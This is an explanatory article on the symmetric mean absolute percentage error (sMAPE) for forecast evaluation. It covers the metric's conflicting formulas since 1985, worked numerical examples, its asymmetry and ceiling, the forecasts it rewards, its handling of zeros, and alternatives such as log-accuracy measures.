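# Symmetric percentage error for comparing point forecasts across many series and long horizons

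## Point forecasts, accuracy measures and the definition of sMAPE

A point forecast is a single predicted number for a future value, such as next month's electricity demand, with no range or probability attached. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) measures how far point forecasts fell from the values that later occurred. Analysts compute it by dividing each absolute error by the average size of the actual value and the forecast, then averaging the resulting percentages. Organisers of forecasting competitions, which compare many methods on the same series, relied on it heavily, and software libraries and machine-learning benchmarks still include it. Forecasters have published at least four formulas for it since 1985, and the same forecasts can get different scores depending on the formula.

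### From a table of errors to one number

The method, series, forecast origin and horizon together identify each error in a comparison of forecasting methods. The forecast origin is the last time for which the method has data when it forecasts. The horizon is the number of time steps from the origin to the predicted value, so a forecast of June's sales from data up to March has a horizon of three months.

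*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes the two ways analysts fill this table, fixed-origin and rolling-origin evaluation. In a fixed-origin test, the data stop at one date and the method predicts every test value from there. In a rolling-origin test, the analyst moves the origin forward through the series and keeps the horizon the same, so each series supplies several test periods and the method can refit as new data arrive. This gives more forecast errors to measure per series, but future values may leak into the training data.

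A fixed-origin test on 1,000 monthly series with an 18-month test period gives 18,000 errors for each method. Ranking the methods requires one number for each, so the analyst has to summarise the errors across series, origins and horizons. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the analyst has choices at each step, and can summarise over series or horizons first, or use a mean at one stage and a median at another.

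Averaging raw errors does not work when the series have different units, because changing a unit can change which method ranks first. Suppose two methods each forecast cement sales in tonnes and museum visitors in thousands. Method P misses by 2 on cement and 5 on visitors, an average of 3.5. Method Q misses by 4 and 2, an average of 3, so it ranks first. If cement is recorded in kilograms instead, P's errors become 2,000 and 5, and Q's become 4,000 and 2. P's average is now about half of Q's, though the forecasts are the same. Even with a common unit, a shop that sells a thousand times as much as another will usually determine the ranking by itself. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, therefore reserve scale-dependent measures for comparisons on the same data and rule them out across data sets on different scales.

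The usual remedy is to divide each error by something in the same units. Dividing by the size of the values themselves gives percentage errors. Another option is to divide by the error of a simple benchmark, usually the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value or, in its seasonal form, the value one season earlier. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, evaluated a range of measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series and favoured those that use a benchmark. For calibrating a model, they recommended dividing each absolute error by that of the naive forecast (their "random walk") and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. Competition organisers mostly chose percentage errors instead.

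### The basic measures on one small series

An example series has the five past values 100, 110, 104, 112 and 120. The forecast origin is the time of the last value. The series has risen by 20 over four steps, an average of 5 a step, so a simple trend method that continues this rise forecasts 125, 130, 135 and 140 for the next four steps. The actual values for those steps are 100, 120, 165 and 60.

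| Horizon | Actual | Forecast | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | sAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125 | 25 | 25.00 | 22.22 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 | 10 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 165 | 135 | 30 | 18.18 | 20.00 |
| 4 | 60 | 140 | 80 | 133.33 | 80.00 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the absolute errors, (25 + 10 + 30 + 80) / 4 = 36.25, in the units of the series.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value alone, multiplies by 100 and averages. Here it is 46.21, mostly because of the fourth point.

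The symmetric absolute percentage error of one forecast (sAPE) has the forecast in the denominator as well:

sAPE = 200 × |actual − forecast| / (|actual| + |forecast|)

The formula uses 200 instead of 100 because it expresses the error as a percentage of the average size of the actual value and the forecast, which is half the sum of their sizes. At horizon 4, the sAPE is 200 × 80 / 200 = 80, while the ordinary percentage error is 133.33. The sMAPE of the series is the mean of its four sAPE values, 32.56. The symmetric median absolute percentage error (sMdAPE) is their median, 21.11, which is halfway between 20.00 and 22.22.

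Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the mean absolute error over the test period by the mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts over the history. In the history above, the naive forecast's absolute errors are 10, 6, 8 and 8, which average 8, so the MASE is 36.25 / 8 = 4.53.

These numbers mean little without another forecast to compare them with. The naive forecast for the test period is 120 at every horizon, and its scores are easy to calculate from the same table.

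| Measure | Trend method | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 36.25 | 31.25 |
| MAPE | 46.21 | 36.82 |
| sMAPE | 32.56 | 29.11 |
| sMdAPE | 21.11 | 24.88 |
| MASE | 4.53 | 3.91 |

The naive forecast does best on every measure except sMdAPE. Its sAPE values are 18.18, 0, 31.58 and 66.67. It did better than the trend method at horizon 4, but sMdAPE does not reflect this because the median of four values does not depend on the size of the largest. The naive forecast's success is less surprising given that, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, it is theoretically the best forecast for a random walk, a series whose steps are pure noise, and any method that beats it there does so by luck.

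The MASE of 4.53 is so high partly because it divides the errors of forecasts up to four steps ahead by 8, which comes from easier forecasts one step ahead. The same authors warn that MASE values from data sets with different horizons are not comparable for this reason. The denominator also depends on which stretch of history the analyst has. The sMdAPE is the median of individual sAPE values, whereas the median sMAPE of a collection is calculated by averaging within each series, so that the series above contributes the single number 32.56, and then taking the median across series. Authors who write "median sMAPE" may mean either, so readers need the formula to know which.

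### How the formula changed between 1985 and 2004

The case for a symmetric version began with criticism of MAPE. J. Scott Armstrong observed in a 1985 book on long-range forecasting that, for positive data, a low forecast can be wrong by at most 100 percent, when the forecast is zero, while a high forecast can be wrong by any percentage. Spyros Makridakis gave a different example in 1993. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 50/150, or 33 percent. If the two numbers are swapped, the error is 50/100, or 50 percent. The sAPE is 40 percent in both cases because its formula is unchanged by the swap. The measure is symmetric only in this sense. Goodwin and Lawton showed in 1999 that, for a fixed actual value, it gives different percentages for high and low forecasts that miss by the same amount.

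Rob Hyndman's *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, traces the published formulas for sMAPE and reports mistakes in nearly all of them. Armstrong's "adjusted MAPE" of 1985 had absolute value signs around the error but none in the denominator, which was the actual value plus the forecast. Benito Flores published half of that quantity in 1986. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993, without crediting Armstrong, and put absolute value signs around the sum in the denominator. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000), the report on a large public test of forecasting methods, omitted those signs and so returned to Armstrong's formula, again without mentioning him. An unpublished 2004 working paper by Zhuo Chen and Yuhong Yang was the first to put absolute value signs around the actual value and the forecast separately. It also dropped the multiplier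 of 100.

In the table, y is the actual value, f is the forecast, and "abs" means absolute value. The last two columns show each formula applied to a single forecast.

| Version | Error of one forecast | True range | y = 9, f = 11 | y = 9, f = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) | 200 × abs(y − f) / (y + f) | −∞ to ∞ | 20 | −3,800 |
| Flores (1986) | 100 × abs(y − f) / (y + f) | −∞ to ∞ | 10 | −1,900 |
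| Makridakis (1993) | 200 × abs(y − f) / abs(y + f) | 0 to ∞ | 20 | 3,800 |
| Makridakis and Hibon (2000) | 200 × abs(y − f) / (y + f) | −∞ to ∞ | 20 | −3,800 |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2 × abs(y − f) / (abs(y) + abs(f)) | 0 to 2 | 0.2 | 2 |

For positive numbers, the versions differ only by a constant factor. With negative numbers they differ in other ways, and most of the ranges their inventors gave are wrong. Armstrong's range of 0 to 200 and Flores's upper limit of 100 hold only if the data and the forecasts are never negative. Makridakis and Hibon's range of −200 to 200 holds if the actual value and the forecast always have the same sign, since two positive numbers give a result between 0 and 200 and two negative ones a result between −200 and 0. With opposite signs there is no limit. If the actual value is 9 and the forecast approaches −9, the error approaches 18 while the sum in the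 denominator approaches zero, so the quotient grows in size without limit. It is positive if the forecast is just above −9 and negative if it is just below. Makridakis's version takes the absolute value of the sum, which prevents negative scores, but the result still has no upper limit.

Chen and Yang's denominator removes both. The distance between the actual value and the forecast cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values, and the denominator is half that sum, so the score is at most 2, or 200 on the percentage scale. It reaches this maximum when the two have opposite signs or exactly one of them is zero. For an actual value of 9, forecasts of −10 and −1,000 both score 200. Hyndman calls this version "clearly the most sensible" if anyone is to use sMAPE at all. The sAPE above is this version multiplied by 100.

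Although most business and economic series are positive, the choice of definition still matters because the formula also includes the forecast, which can be negative. Hewamalage and colleagues attribute the missing absolute values in the M3 paper to every series in the competition being positive, but Hyndman noted on Hyndsight that some of the submitted forecasts were negative. He tried each definition and could not reproduce the published results with any of them. For the winning method, Theta, he calculated 12.76 using separate absolute values, compared with 13.01 in the competition paper. This difference is larger than the published gap between first and second place.

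Sources also disagree about who introduced sMAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues trace the idea to Makridakis in 1993, while Chen and colleagues trace it to Armstrong. Hyndman's evidence suggests that Armstrong had the idea and Makridakis named it. Hyndman also reported a mistake of his own. He and Koehler wrote in 2006 that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily, but they defined an error as actual minus forecast, and MAPE is harsher on forecasts that are too high, which have negative errors under that definition. Hyndman (2025) reviewed the history again in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, published in the practitioners' journal *Foresight* forty years after Armstrong's book. In the blog post, he says he prefers plain MAPE where it makes sense and MASE otherwise.

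### Before comparing two published figures

The factor of 2 is the most misleading difference because it is hard to notice. The trend forecasts in the worked example have an sMAPE of 32.56, or 16.28 by Flores's formula, or 0.33 by Chen and Yang's. Readers will notice that 0.33 is on a different scale, but if they see 16.28 in one paper and 32.56 in another, they will probably conclude that the first method is twice as good. On non-negative data, any score above 100 rules out the halved version, but good methods rarely score that high. The surest check is to compute the naive forecast's sMAPE on the same data, with the factor of 2, and see whether the result equals the published baseline or is double it.

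The name given to a version of sMAPE is a poor guide to its formula. PerMetrics' *SMAPE*, the documentation of a software library, describes one version that runs from 0 to 200 percent and another that runs from 0 to 2. It labels the first as the M3 version and the second as Armstrong's original, but both have separate absolute values in the denominator, which neither source had. Stating the formula and its range together avoids this confusion. NeuroBench's *sMAPE*, the definition for a forecasting task in a benchmark suite for brain-inspired computing, gives the factor of 200, the separate absolute values and the range from 0 to 200 on one page.

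The absolute values matter for any data that can go below zero, such as temperatures, growth rates or stock returns, and for positive data if a method extrapolates a falling trend too far. Hyndman and Koehler found negative sMAPEs in their own examples, which included monthly returns on Disney shares. In practice, people often first notice a problem when they see a value that should be impossible. On a SAS user forum, Eric asked why SAS Forecast Server showed sMAPE values above 200, which should be the maximum. A SAS employee replied that the product used a different definition from the one Eric had looked up.

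Even with the absolute values in the right place, the formula is undefined when the actual value and the forecast are both zero, because it divides zero by zero. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, points out that when the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast scores the maximum of 2. If the forecast is also zero, the analyst decides the score. Some programmers count it as a perfect forecast with an error of 0, and others leave the point out of the average.

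Some forecasters have changed the denominator to avoid the problem, but the abbreviation "msMAPE" is ambiguous. Chen and colleagues use it for a modification by Chen and Yang that adds a term to the denominator. Hewamalage and colleagues use it for a 2017 formula by Suilin that keeps the denominator from falling below 0.6. The International Institute of Forecasters' newsletter, *Oracle June 2025*, uses it for Slawek Smyl's new "Sparse-Proof MAPE".

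With the unmodified formula, the convention for handling zero over zero can decide which method ranks first. For example, a slow-moving spare part might have sales of 0 in eight of ten test periods and 1 in the other two. One method forecasts 0 throughout and another forecasts 0.1. The second method never produces zero over zero, so its sMAPE is 192.73 under any convention. If a correct forecast of zero counts as an error of 0, the first method scores 40 and ranks first. If the analyst drops those eight points, only its two misses remain, so it scores 200 and ranks second.

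## What sMAPE rewards and penalises

### Two kinds of symmetry

sMAPE owes its name to one kind of symmetry: swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves the sAPE unchanged. But forecasters choose only the forecast, so they need to know what happens when the actual value stays put and the forecast moves. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 110 has an sAPE of 200 × 10 / 210 = 9.52, while a forecast of 90 has an sAPE of 200 × 10 / 190 = 10.53. Both miss by 10, but the lower forecast makes the denominator smaller. MAPE gives each of them 10 percent.

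Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, made this objection and found that the imbalance is worst for large errors. With the actual value still at 100, forecasts that miss by 50 score 40.00 if they are too high and 66.67 if they are too low. For misses of 90, the scores are 62.07 and 163.64. They also showed that a larger absolute error can sometimes get a lower score. For example, a forecast of 160 misses by 60 and scores 46.15, but a forecast of 50 misses by 50 and scores 66.67. Tabataba et al. (2017), in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts*, plotted both measures and concluded that sMAPE is "significantly biased toward the large forecasts".

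Rob Hyndman replied on Hyndsight that the importance of symmetry depends entirely on the problem, and that he did not find the argument very useful. A shop that loses the same amount on each unit of surplus or shortage has reason to treat forecasts of 110 and 90 alike when demand is 100, as MAPE does. An epidemiologist may care more about ratios, and consider a forecast of double the true number of cases as bad as a forecast of half. sMAPE gives both forecasts 66.67, while MAPE gives them 100 and 50.

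sMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more heavily than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 gets a larger error than a forecast of 110. Some reference material gets this wrong. The PerMetrics documentation says that every version of sMAPE penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily, which is true of MAPE instead. The survey *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) says that overestimates and underestimates of the same magnitude contribute identical errors.

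Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen defend the formula on other grounds in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*. Because measurements have errors, they treat both the recorded value and the forecast as approximations of a third number. Their measure of closeness is the smallest percentage within which both values can approximate the same number. For 100 and 150 it is 20 percent, because both are within 20 percent of 125. In general it equals the absolute difference divided by the sum, which is half the sAPE. The argument suits noisy instrument readings better than a sales ledger, where the recorded figure is usually much more certain than the forecast.

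### How the score grows with the size of the error

For positive values, the sAPE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value. Let r be the log error, the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that the forecast is the actual value times e^r. The actual value then cancels from the formula:

sAPE = 200 × |e^r − 1| / (e^r + 1)

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r/2) turns the fraction into the hyperbolic tangent of |r|/2:

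sAPE = 200 × tanh(|r| / 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, starts at 0 with a slope of 1 and levels off at 1. A forecast that is twice the actual value and one that is half of it have the same absolute value of r, so they get the same score. The table shows how the score changes as forecasts get worse, with ordinary percentage errors for comparison.

| Forecast wrong by a factor of | 100 × absolute log error | sAPE | Percentage error if too high | Percentage error if too low |
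|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.53 | 9.52 | 10 | 9.09 |
| 2 | 69.31 | 66.67 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 230.26 | 163.64 | 900 | 90 |
| 100 | 460.52 | 196.04 | 9,900 | 99 |

When r is small, tanh(|r|/2) is almost exactly |r|/2, so the sAPE is close to 100 times the absolute log error. It falls short by a fraction of about r²/12, which is less than 0.1 percent when the forecast is off by a factor of 1.1 and about 4 percent when it is off by a factor of 2. If all the forecasts are this close, sMAPE is nearly 100 times the average absolute log error.

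They diverge for larger errors because the difference between the forecast and the actual value becomes almost as large as their sum, and the sAPE cannot go above 200. Making the ratio 1 percent worse adds about 1 point near a perfect forecast, 0.9 points when the forecast is wrong by a factor of 2, 0.3 at a factor of 10 and 0.04 at a factor of 100. Going from a tenfold error to a hundredfold error adds 32 points, about as much as going from a perfect forecast to one that is 39 percent too high.

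NeuroBench uses sMAPE for predicting chaotic functions partly because some predictions diverge to infinity, and the maximum score of 200 allows those runs to be included in an average. The same ceiling means that sMAPE barely distinguishes a bad forecast from a far worse one, which matters most at long horizons, where large errors are common.

### Which forecast has the lowest expected error

A forecaster who is unsure of the outcome has to reduce a distribution of possible values to one number, and the best number depends on the error measure. Gneiting (2009) sets out the standard results in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. The mean of the distribution minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. For MAPE, the best forecast is the median of the distribution formed by dividing the probability density at each outcome by the outcome and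 rescaling. This gives small outcomes more weight, so the best forecast is lower than the ordinary median.

The differences are easy to calculate for a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its median is exp(μ) and its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), which is higher because of the long upper tail. Dividing the density by the outcome gives another lognormal distribution with μ − σ² in place of μ, so the best forecast under MAPE is exp(μ − σ²).

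By the tanh formula, sMAPE rises with the distance between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. The logarithm of the outcome has a symmetric distribution with a single peak at μ, so the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is exp(μ). The table gives the best forecasts for a quantity with a median of 100. "Relative error" is Gneiting's term for the absolute error divided by the forecast.

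| Measure | Best forecast | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | exp(μ + σ²/2) | 113.3 | 164.9 |
| Absolute error | exp(μ) | 100 | 100 |
| sMAPE | exp(μ) | 100 | 100 |
| MAPE | exp(μ − σ²) | 77.9 | 36.8 |
| Relative error | exp(μ + σ²) | 128.4 | 271.8 |

The sAPE is the harmonic mean of two measures, the absolute error as a percentage of the actual value and as a percentage of the forecast. For an actual value of 100 and a forecast of 150, these are 50 percent and 33.3 percent, and their harmonic mean is 40 percent. Minimising the first measure pulls the forecast down, while minimising the second pulls it up. The two effects cancel if the outcome is lognormal.

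A good forecaster can score badly on sMAPE because of the summary they choose to report. Suppose three forecasters all know the true distribution, with σ = 1. Numerical integration gives an expected sMAPE of about 70 for the one who reports the median, 77 for the mean and 94 for the best forecast under MAPE. An organiser who sees only the scores would conclude that the first forecaster knows more. If a warehouse manager adds up forecasts for a thousand products to plan total capacity, the mean is the right summary, and the sMAPE winner's total will be 39 percent too low on average.

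For positive outcomes in general, setting the derivative of the expected sAPE to zero gives a condition on the forecast f:

E[Y / (Y + f)² when Y < f] = E[Y / (Y + f)² when Y > f]

Here Y is the unknown outcome, and each side of the condition counts outcomes outside its range as zero. The condition makes f the median of a reweighted distribution. Outcomes equal to f get the most weight, and an outcome k times f gets the same weight as an outcome of f/k. Outcomes far from f get little weight because the score has almost stopped rising there.

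If the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, the mean and the median are both 100. The forecast that minimises expected sMAPE is about 100.5, compared with 86.6 for MAPE. sMAPE does favour high forecasts, as Tabataba et al. describe, but in this case it moves the best forecast only half a percent above the median.

The condition holds at every flat point of the expected score, including maxima, and at least one published proof mistakes a maximum for a minimum. Kreinovich and colleagues consider two values that a single estimate should summarise, set the derivative to zero and conclude that the geometric mean of the two values minimises the total sMAPE. It is actually the worst choice between them. If the outcome is equally likely to be 100 or 400, a forecast of 200, the geometric mean, is wrong by a factor of 2 either way and scores 66.67. A forecast of either 100 or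 400 scores 0 half the time and 120 the other half, for an average of 60.

The flattening of the tanh curve explains this result. Moving a forecast away from an outcome it matches exactly adds more error than the same proportional move towards a distant outcome removes, so sMAPE encourages forecasters to choose one possible outcome. Between any two neighbouring possible values, the expected score is always lowest at one of the two. If the actual values are counts, such as units sold, the best forecast is therefore always a whole number, even when expected demand is a fraction. Kolassa lists this among the measure's faults.

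### Judging forecasts by the measure they were made for

Gneiting's main argument is that it is not meaningful to ask for "a forecast" and then pick an error measure. He illustrates this with a simulation in which three forecasters predict a volatile daily asset value 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows the data-generating process and reports the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always says 5 and the "pessimist" always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist wins narrowly on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and by a factor of 18 on absolute percentage error. The optimist wins on relative error, 0.87 to 0.97.

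Gneiting then adds "Mr. Bayes", who has the statistician's knowledge but tailors the forecast to each measure. Mr. Bayes reports 0.455 times the statistician's number for absolute error and 2.366 times it for relative error, and scores 0.86 and 0.75, better than any of the others. For percentage error, the best he can do is forecast a number barely above zero. The statistician therefore did worse because the forecasts were not tailored to the measure. Organisers can prevent this by announcing the measure in advance, or by asking for a particular summary, such as the mean, and using a measure that this summary minimises.

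Stephan Kolassa applied the point to forecasting competitions in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), an invited commentary on the M4 competition. He restates in *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* that the forecasts minimising MAE or MASE coincide with the one minimising squared error only if the predictive distribution is symmetric, and that the best forecast under MAPE differs from both. A competition scored by sMAPE therefore tests both how well entrants predict the future distribution and which summary of it they submit.

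The same applies to an analyst who never trains a model on sMAPE but uses it to choose between finished ones. Choosing the model with the lowest error on a measure imposes that measure's properties on the forecasts, as R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) explains. Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. This matters in practice because percentage errors are common in business. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, published between 1995 and 2007, 44 to 52 percent of respondents used them.

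Some researchers doubt that the mismatch matters much. *Forecasting and loss functions*, a paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, argues that organisations use the same forecast for many purposes, so matching it to one measure is impractical, and that there is little evidence that matching would change which methods do best. Bower (2025), in *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry*, argues that other factors influence forecasters' behaviour much more than an asymmetric measure does. Both objections are strongest when uncertainty is small. With σ = 0.1, the best forecasts under squared error and MAPE differ by only about 1.5 percent, which would affect few rankings. With σ = 1, the best forecast under squared error is 4.5 times the best under MAPE.

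Forecasters who produce a full distribution can avoid the problem. Berry, Helman and West (2018), in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*, simulate many possible paths of a supermarket item's daily sales over the next two weeks. They can extract the point forecast that suits each error measure from the same simulations, so they don't need a new model when the measure changes.

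### Zeros, small values and changes of sign

When the actual value is zero, every nonzero forecast has an sAPE of 200, so a forecast of 0.001 scores as badly as a forecast of a million. Actual values close to zero cause a milder version of the problem. If the actual value is 0.01 and the forecast is 0.1, the sAPE is 163.64, even though the difference may be too small to matter.

Zeros also change which forecast is best. Suppose an item sells nothing on 45 percent of days, one unit on 30 percent and three units on 25 percent. Its daily sales have a mean of 1.05 and a median of 1. If a correct forecast of zero counts as an error of 0, the expected scores are as follows.

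| Forecast | Expected sAPE | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.0 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 115.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.05 (the mean) | 115.5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 120.0 | 1.95 |

The best forecast under sMAPE is zero, even though the item sells on most days. A shop that stocked according to this forecast would have nothing to sell. MAE also leads to zero forecasts for slow-moving items, as R-bloggers notes, but only once at least half the days have no sales, and the threshold for sMAPE is lower. Let p be the share of days with no sales and m the average sAPE of the best nonzero forecast on the other days. Forecasting zero has the lower expected score when p / (1 − p) is greater than 1 − m/200. If m is 60, the threshold is about 41 percent of days with no sales.

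Analysts often choose sMAPE for data with zeros because MAPE is undefined there. Kolassa concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous", and the danger is clearest for such data. Dropping the zeros and using MAPE is no better, because the treatment of zeros strongly affects both the MAPE and the forecast that minimises it, as Kolassa (2023) argues in *How We Deal with Zero Actuals Has a Huge Impact*.

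The sAPE also reaches its maximum of 200 whenever the forecast and the actual value have opposite signs. If the temperature is 1°C, a forecast of −1°C scores 200, and so does a forecast of −30°C. In Fahrenheit, the first pair becomes 33.8 and 30.2, and the sAPE is 11.25. No version of the formula can fix this, because zero is an arbitrary point on both scales and a percentage of either temperature has no physical meaning. *Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (Morley, Brito and Welling, 2018) advises against relative errors for Celsius temperatures for this reason. Growth rates and profits have a true zero, but they can be positive or negative, so a small error near zero can still get the maximum score.

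### Modified denominators

The most common repair is to stop the denominator from getting too small. Suilin's 2017 version, which Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, adopted for three data sets containing zeros, replaces the sum of absolute values with

max(|actual| + |forecast| + ε, 0.5 + ε), with ε = 0.1

The denominator is then at least 0.6, and a correct forecast of zero scores 0 without any special convention. If the numerator keeps its factor of 200, a forecast of 0.1 for an actual value of zero scores 33.33 instead of 200. The published description replaces the whole denominator, which was half the sum in the original formula, with the new expression. Code that follows this description literally will produce scores half as large.

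Larger errors on zeros still incur heavy penalties. A forecast of 1 when nothing sells scores 181.82, and a forecast of 10 scores 198.02. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara also rounded their forecasts to whole numbers when the data were whole numbers. On such data, the sum of the actual value and the forecast is either 0 or at least 1, so the minimum applies only when both are zero. In all other cases, the repair only adds 0.1 to the denominator.

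It also does not remove the incentive to forecast zero. For the earlier spare part, which sold one unit in each of two of ten periods and none in the rest, a constant forecast of 0 scores 36.36, a forecast of 0.1 scores 56.67, and the true mean of 0.2 scores 77.95. The forecast of 0 still scores best, though by much less than under ordinary sMAPE with zero over zero counted as 0, where the three forecasts score 40, 192.73 and 186.67.

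The fixed minimum also makes the score depend on the unit of measurement, a problem that percentage errors were meant to solve. If actual sales are 200 units and the forecast is 100, the modified score is 66.64. In thousands of units, the same values are 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 33.33. For values above the threshold, the asymmetry between high and low forecasts remains, as Hewamalage and colleagues pointed out in their 2022 survey. The formula is still in use. For example, *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) applies it with ε = 0.1 to two data sets with values close to zero.

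Smyl (2025), in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, proposed another modification for series with non-negative forecasts and actual values. He designed it to work for large values as well as for sparse series (those with many zeros). In a commentary published alongside it in *Foresight*, *Know Your Errors!*, Kolassa (2025) called for simulations of how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations. This is a sensible test for a new formula, because a measure can give every forecast a finite score and still favour a useless one. Any simulation should include a series that is mostly zeros and check whether a method given the true distribution can score better than a constant forecast of zero.

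Another approach keeps the ordinary percentage error but limits how large it can get. The mean arctangent absolute percentage error, which Kim and Kim introduced in 2016, takes the arctangent of each absolute percentage error. When the actual value is zero, every nonzero forecast, however large or small, therefore scores π/2 instead of infinity, just as it scores 200 under sMAPE. The measure also keeps MAPE's preference for low forecasts. When the actual value is positive, a forecast of zero scores only π/4, while very high forecasts approach π/2.

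### Log errors as an alternative

If the data are positive, an analyst can average the log errors directly. Tofallis recommends the log of the accuracy ratio, which is the prediction divided by the actual value. Like sMAPE, it treats doubling and halving alike. Unlike sMAPE, it has no ceiling, and a hundredfold error has twice the log error of a tenfold one. Tofallis proved that a regression model fitted by least squares on this measure predicts the geometric mean, whereas a model fitted to minimise MAPE predicts no simple statistic.

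He also ran simulations in which random errors multiply the true value, so the scatter grows with the size of the variable. The log measure was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model, but multiplicative errors are the most favourable setting for logarithms. The log measure's advantage over sMAPE should be smaller, because under lognormal errors expected sMAPE is also lowest at the geometric mean.

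Morley and colleagues came to the same ratio from space physics, where the flux of electrons in the Earth's radiation belts can vary by several orders of magnitude. They wanted a measure that treats errors by the same factor equally in both directions, is easy to interpret and is not sensitive to a few bad data points. In their view, sMAPE reduces MAPE's asymmetry, but dividing by the average of the forecast and the observation makes the percentage hard to interpret. Their median symmetric accuracy is

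100 × (exp(median of |log error|) − 1)

Taking the exponential turns the typical log error back into a percentage. A value of 100 means half of the forecasts were within a factor of 2 of the actual values. The four trend forecasts in the earlier worked example were wrong by factors of 1.25, 1.08, 1.22 and 2.33, which gives a median symmetric accuracy of 23.6 percent. Lower values are better, despite the name.

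Median symmetric accuracy is closely related to sMdAPE. Each sAPE is an increasing function of the absolute log error, so sorting forecasts by one also sorts them by the other, and the middle forecast is the same. With an odd number of forecasts, the two measures therefore always rank methods identically. With an even number, averaging the two middle values can cause small discrepancies. If the median symmetric accuracy is z percent, sMdAPE is 200z / (200 + z), which gives 21.1 for the trend forecasts. Unlike sMdAPE, median symmetric accuracy gives a number that readers can interpret and has no ceiling of 200.

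Morley and colleagues also define a signed version, the symmetric signed percentage bias, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. It takes the median of the signed log errors, converts the median's absolute value to a percentage in the same way and restores the sign. The trend forecasts have a bias of +16.4 percent. sMAPE cannot show the direction of bias because it discards the direction of every error.

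These log measures cannot replace sMAPE on data with zeros, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A single forecast of zero for a positive value makes the average log error infinite, and a forecast only slightly above zero can dominate the average, especially after squaring. A few such errors barely affect the median, but it ignores how large they are. For positive series with moderate errors, the average log error gives almost the same result as sMAPE, is simpler to interpret and has no arbitrary limit. For demand with many zeros, an analyst who needs the average level of sales is better off with squared errors, scaled to make the series comparable, because the mean minimises them even when the data contain zeros.

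## How means, medians and other summaries change a comparison

With any error measure, a comparison across many series gives each method a long list of scores, usually many low ones and a few very high ones. In *Telescope*, Bauer, Leznik and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of their own forecasting program and seven other methods on 400 series. The best of the nine had a mean sMAPE of 19.46 percent, with a standard deviation across series of 27.96. Since sMAPE cannot be negative, no score can be more than 19.46 points below that mean, so a standard deviation this large requires some scores far above it.

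A few such series can decide a ranking. Armstrong and Collopy describe Chris Chatfield's re-examination of the M-Competition, a 1982 test of forecasting methods on 1,001 series. Five series determined the ranking by root mean square error, which squares the errors before averaging them, and the other 996 had little effect. This case is extreme because squared errors also depend on the units of each series, but percentage errors have a milder form of the same problem. Researchers often report a median for this reason, alongside the mean or instead of it.

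### One comparison with two winners

The table gives the sMAPE of two methods on the same five series.

| Series | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 |
| 5 | 90 | 25 |
| Mean | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Median | 8 | 12 |

Method B has the lower mean error, and method A has the lower median. The mean is the total error divided by the number of series, so a company that will use one method for every series can use the mean to estimate its error per series. The median is the score that a method matches or beats on at least half of the series, so it describes performance on a typical series.

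A company that has to act on every forecast should prefer B, because A's errors of 60 and 90 would affect its decisions. If staff replace the obviously bad forecasts before anyone uses them, A's lower errors elsewhere may matter more. With so few series, it also makes sense to look at the two large errors before choosing a summary. Armstrong and Collopy mention mistakes in recording the data as one source of extreme errors, and correcting a mistyped value is better than hiding it with a median.

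### How far the 200 percent ceiling limits outliers

sMAPE needs protection from outliers less than MAPE does, because no series can score above 200. In a comparison of 1,000 series, one series can therefore add at most 0.2 points to the mean. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, give an example of what can happen without a ceiling. They studied sales forecasts for 412 household and personal care products, which managers at the manufacturer had adjusted by hand. The MAPE of the adjusted forecasts was 56.85 percent, but trimming the most extreme 2 percent of errors brought it down to 37.22. The worst 2 percent of forecasts can never contribute more than 4 points to a mean sMAPE.

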